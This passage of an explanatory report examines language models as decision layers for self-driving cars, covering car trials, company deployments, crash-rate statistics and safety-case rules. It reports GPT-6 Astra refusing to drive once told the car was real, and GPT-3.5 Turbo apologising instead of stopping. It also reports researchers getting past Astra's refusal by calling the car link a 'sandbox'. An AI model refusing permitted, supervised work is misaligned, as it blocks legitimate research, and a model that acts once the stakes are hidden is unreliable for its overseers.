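A model that always answers "maintain speed" would pass all of these tests, even though it would hit the lorry. The model in the cyclist test was just as consistent, and the experts judged it wrong.

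Moondream 2B, one of the models Gangisetty and colleagues tested, gave the same answer to reworded weather questions 80% of the time. In clear daylight, it answered only 36.6% of them correctly, worse than chance, because it tended to say "yes" whatever the image showed. When the researchers added fog, rain or snow to a clear image, its answer changed only 13.4% of the time. Some answers should have stayed the same, but probably not 86.6% of them.

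Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can make decisions more consistent but less accurate. With two options, a vote of three raises a 60% chance of the right answer to 64.8%, but lowers a 40% chance to 35.2%. Ok and colleagues found something similar when they combined answers from two orderings. The answers flipped less often, partly because they settled on the same wrong option.

A stability test therefore needs scenes where the answer should change. *Language2Drive*, by You, Fan and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to instructions by pairing drives that start from the same scene but require different manoeuvres, such as turning left and going straight. A car that always turns left would succeed in half of such drives but never in both drives of a pair. Among the main systems tested in CARLA, 93.2% of successful drives had no successful counterpart under the other instruction.

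To test template selection, a developer could pair the lorry scene with a copy that adds a motorcycle close behind in the left lane. The decision layer passes only if, in every order and wording, it changes lanes in the first scene and stays in its lane in the second.

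## From simulation to public roads

Most experiments so far have used simulators, recorded drives or written prompts. Researchers have also let language models influence real cars, usually on closed courses and with a person in the driver's seat. A few companies now use related models on public roads, though not to choose from a list of templates.

### Trials in test cars

Cui and colleagues describe three projects from their group at Purdue University. In the first, Talk2Drive, people in a Lexus gave spoken commands such as "I'm really in a hurry now". GPT-4 received each command over a 4G connection and returned code that changed the car's target speed and path-following settings, while Autoware drove the car. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let general-purpose models steer a Toyota Corolla directly in *DrivingBench*.

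| Model in the car | What it set | Amount of driving | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over 4G (Talk2Drive) | speed and path-following settings | 7 drivers | 1.2 to 1.9 s |
| 8-billion-parameter model on board | controller settings | 7 drivers, about 210 trips | 1.6 to 2.0 s |
| small diffusion model on board | a parking space | 300 instructions | 0.18 s |
| small diffusion model on board | a drive of 28 to 38 m | 300 instructions | 0.32 s |
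| four general-purpose models (DrivingBench) | steering and speed | 11 attempts | 4.9 to 22.2 s |

Talk2Drive's motorway and junction tests took place on a proving ground in Indiana, and its parking tests took place in a stadium car park. Software checked the format of GPT-4's code and blocked impossible requests, such as a left lane change from the leftmost lane. A person always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

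In these tests, people took over when they disliked how the car drove, so the takeover rate measures satisfaction more than safety. The test of the on-board model included one trip with the model and one with a standard controller for each instruction. The published rates are consistent with 105 instructions, with 24 takeovers for the standard controller and 7 for the model. These counts show a clear preference for the model, but they come from only seven people.

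When Talk2Drive turned left at a junction without yielding, the time to collision was 0.89 to 1.04 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for human drivers. Cui and colleagues treat anything below 1.5 seconds as unsafe, and both the system and the humans scored zero for time to collision. The system still got a higher overall driving score because it drove more smoothly. The researchers conclude that a delay of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds rules out GPT-4 for emergency braking or collision avoidance.

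The diffusion models were much faster because they fill in many tokens of the answer at once. They followed 95% of the parking instructions and 86% of the driving instructions. An 86% success rate over about 30 metres is still far too low for driving in traffic.

### Eleven attempts at a cone course

The DrivingBench course was 127 metres long and ran between cones in a car park. The models received camera images and set a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 metres a second, and a duration. The car kept moving on its current command while the model generated the next one, and braked when that command's duration ended. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

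GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, taking nearly five minutes to drive what should take a person well under a minute. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking. Claude Fable 5.1 got as far as 45% of the course, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first turn.

Eight of the eleven attempts failed at that turn, where the models misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Delay made things worse, because the car had typically driven about 4 metres between taking an image and accepting the command Astra based on it. After its second attempt, Grok correctly concluded that it should send each command before the previous one ran out, but it failed to do so in its third.

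Picking a template is easier, because perception software would locate the lane and a planner would steer. But the trial also exposed a failure that could affect any decision layer. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive once it learned that the car was real. Ramabadran and colleagues told it that a licensed driver was ready to brake, but this only made it refuse earlier. They solved the problem by giving the model less information about the physical stakes and calling the connection a "sandbox".

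Constrained decoding would keep a written refusal from reaching the driving software, but it is an uncomfortable fix for a safety-critical system because it would force the model to output a template name instead.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found a refusal in Talk2Drive as well. They ran its software on a laptop, without a car, and gave four models 30 spoken commands each. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" with an apology and no action. Another command was to slow down and move right, but the speech recogniser passed an empty text to Claude Opus 4.5, which still returned a change to the left lane.

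Newer models were also slower. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, GPT-5.2 took 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash once took 105 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 metres a second to travel more than 3 kilometres. Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such delays occur, but a car has to be able to cope with them.

### What companies have on the road

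Waymo's robotaxis are the clearest case of a vision-language model influencing driverless cars that carry passengers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes, alongside a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. Both feed a decoder that produces the car's trajectory. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectory.

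This model advises a planner. According to the slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), its output includes text and embeddings (lists of numbers that encode information for other parts of the network). Waymo doesn't say how often the model's output changes what the car does.

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov calls a single large model "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". The article gives three reasons for combining separate components: large models can respond slowly and unpredictably, they judge positions poorly, and engineers can test components one at a time.

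Waymo also uses Gemini to talk to passengers. According to *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026), a passenger can ask the assistant to have the car pull over, but the assistant can't control the car's movement or route and doesn't receive live driving data.

Other models process data after the drive. Waymo's "Critic" models search driving logs for poor decisions, which the company then uses in training. NVIDIA uses a model called AlpaJudge to score written reasoning and select training examples. These models affect how later versions drive, but they don't choose manoeuvres for a car on the road.

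The Chinese carmaker XPeng has put a vision-language-action model in customers' cars. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the full rollout began on 22 September. XPeng's chairman compares the model's smaller version with other Level 2 systems, which require the driver to supervise at all times. Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (2026) describes software that lets the model run in real time on NVIDIA's Orin-X chips.

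XPeng is also testing the model in robotaxis. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段* (2026) that the company has permission to test them in Guangzhou with nobody in the driver's seat. It also reports that the model generates several trajectories and selects the most human-like one. The model therefore chooses a path rather than a named manoeuvre, and it is unclear how much language contributes to that choice.

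NVIDIA's latest model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is further from public use, and NVIDIA offers it to developers as a starting point. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the 2-billion-parameter model goes from camera image to trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds on a car computer and writes out its reasoning only when needed. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to use Alpamayo software in future cars, including some that need no driver under set conditions.

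*Alpamayo-R1*, which describes an earlier model in the series, reports a test drive in real city traffic without human intervention and a response time of 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. The lack of intervention means little unless the distance driven is known.

Ramabadran and colleagues also mention two older systems, LINGO-2 and DriveVLM. Wayve tested LINGO-2, a vision-language-action model, on public roads in 2024. DriveVLM produces driving decisions and a rough trajectory for a conventional planner to refine. It is the closest of these systems to the template design. None of the companies above describes using a general-purpose language model to pick from a fixed list of templates in public traffic.

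### No collisions in 1,000 trips

Even a perfect score in a simulator would leave a fairly high collision rate possible. If a system has no collisions in *n* independent trips, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*. After 1,000 trips without a collision, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Someone who made two trips a day at that rate would have about two collisions a year. Reason–Imagine–Act had two collisions in its 1,000 trips, so its true rate could plausibly be even higher.

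Comparing two good systems takes even more driving. Suppose a safety check halves the collision rate from 0.4% to 0.2% of trips. A developer would need about 11,700 trips with the check and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual significance level. Simulators can run that many trips, but only if the language model is fast and cheap enough to query that often.

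Simulating more trips reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If the simulated drivers never behave like real ones, even a million trips will give a precise estimate of how the system performs in unrealistic traffic.

A collision rate per trip also can't be compared directly with human crash rates, which are usually given by distance travelled. Two collisions in 1,000 trips would mean one every 500 kilometres if the trips averaged 1 kilometre, but one every 2,500 kilometres if they averaged 5. The collisions compared must also be of similar severity, since a simulator may count light contact that human drivers wouldn't report.

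Real-road tests have similar counting problems. *EponaX* (2026) tested a driving model, though not a language model, over about 240 kilometres in Shanghai. The safety driver intervened 64 times, or about 27 times per 100 kilometres. Only 12 of these were for safety, or 5 per 100 kilometres (95% interval roughly 2.6 to 8.7). One route had 10.3 safety interventions per 100 kilometres, about three times the rate on the others. Interventions also can't be counted as crashes, because nobody knows what would have happened if the driver had waited.

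Waymo has driven enough to compare its crash rate directly with that of human drivers. Tsui's slides cover more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. They report 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These are the company's own figures, but no test of a template system has matched distance and location in this way. By August 2026, the total had passed 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), compared with about 620 miles for a thousand simulated trips of 1 kilometre.

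The rarer a type of crash is, the more driving it takes to show that an autonomous car has it no more often than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of serious crash once every 10 million miles. Showing that a car does no worse would take about 30 million miles without such a crash. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 300 days to cover that distance. If the developer replaced the model halfway through, it could count the first 150 days only with a good argument that the new model is at least as safe as the old one.

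### Rules that are not yet in force

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The regulation isn't binding yet, although many announcements describe it as adopted. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

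The regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must have a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel set of UN rules, which requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. These requirements would apply to a language model in the decision layer as one part of the whole driving system.

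*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

XPeng's plans abroad depend on a different UN rule, Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026) reports that XPeng's chairman believes the rule will let "autonomous driving" enter the EU legally. That wording is misleading because the driver remains responsible under the rule. 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) reports that XPeng plans to start global deliveries in the first half of 2027.

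### Three standards for a safety case

Technical standards give manufacturers more detailed guidance on what a safety case should contain. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a correct answer that comes too late. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before a full standard is ready. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but doesn't prescribe a design.

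Feakins and colleagues tried to build part of such a case for a language model that helps control a car. They chose one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes, a model that is too slow and a model whose behaviour doesn't match what people intend. ISO/PAS 8800 calls matching those intentions "value alignment", and its suggested methods include adversarial tests and stating the desired values explicitly. With a commercial chatbot model, stating the values often means writing instructions in the prompt. The refusal to stop shows how an instruction-following model can still behave in ways people don't intend.

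They had to leave parts of their argument incomplete. Their bench test contradicted the claim that answers arrive in time, and they could not say how a monitor would reliably catch misaligned behaviour. They also concluded that models that reason in writing are entirely unsuitable for cars. That is fair for the remote models they tested, but it seems too broad, since Alpamayo 2 Edge can reason and still respond in under 0.2 seconds.

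### Why a remote model is hard to approve

The most obvious problem is delay. A safety case needs an upper limit on response time, but neither the carmaker nor the model's provider controls the mobile network that connects the car to the model. Cui and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds of network delay under stable conditions, and a tunnel could cut the connection entirely. Waymo computes driving decisions on board, using hardware that its *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes as engineered for "deterministic, low-latency performance".

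Carmakers also can't easily show how another company's general-purpose model was developed. Feakins and colleagues explain that the industry normally traces a learned component from data collection through to testing. A carmaker that pays to use a chatbot model has no control over its training data and little access to its inner workings.

Model updates are a further difficulty because test results apply only to the version tested. If the provider changes the model, the manufacturer has to decide which tests to repeat before the new version reaches the road. A contract requiring the provider to keep the version fixed and give notice before withdrawing it would help, but the manufacturer would still have to test the replacement.

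Running a model with downloadable weights in the car would remove the need for a network connection and prevent unannounced changes to the model, but the history of the training data would still be missing.

A manufacturer could also make a safety case that doesn't depend on the language model. Ordinary software would check which templates are safe at each moment, and the model could choose only among those. The manufacturer would then have to show that the car stays safe even if the model picks the worst permitted template every time or returns nothing. Safety would depend on perception, the safety check and the fallback, which engineers can test without the model. But the manufacturer couldn't then cite the model as a reason to consider the car safe, and would have to justify including it by better progress, comfort or handling of unusual requests.
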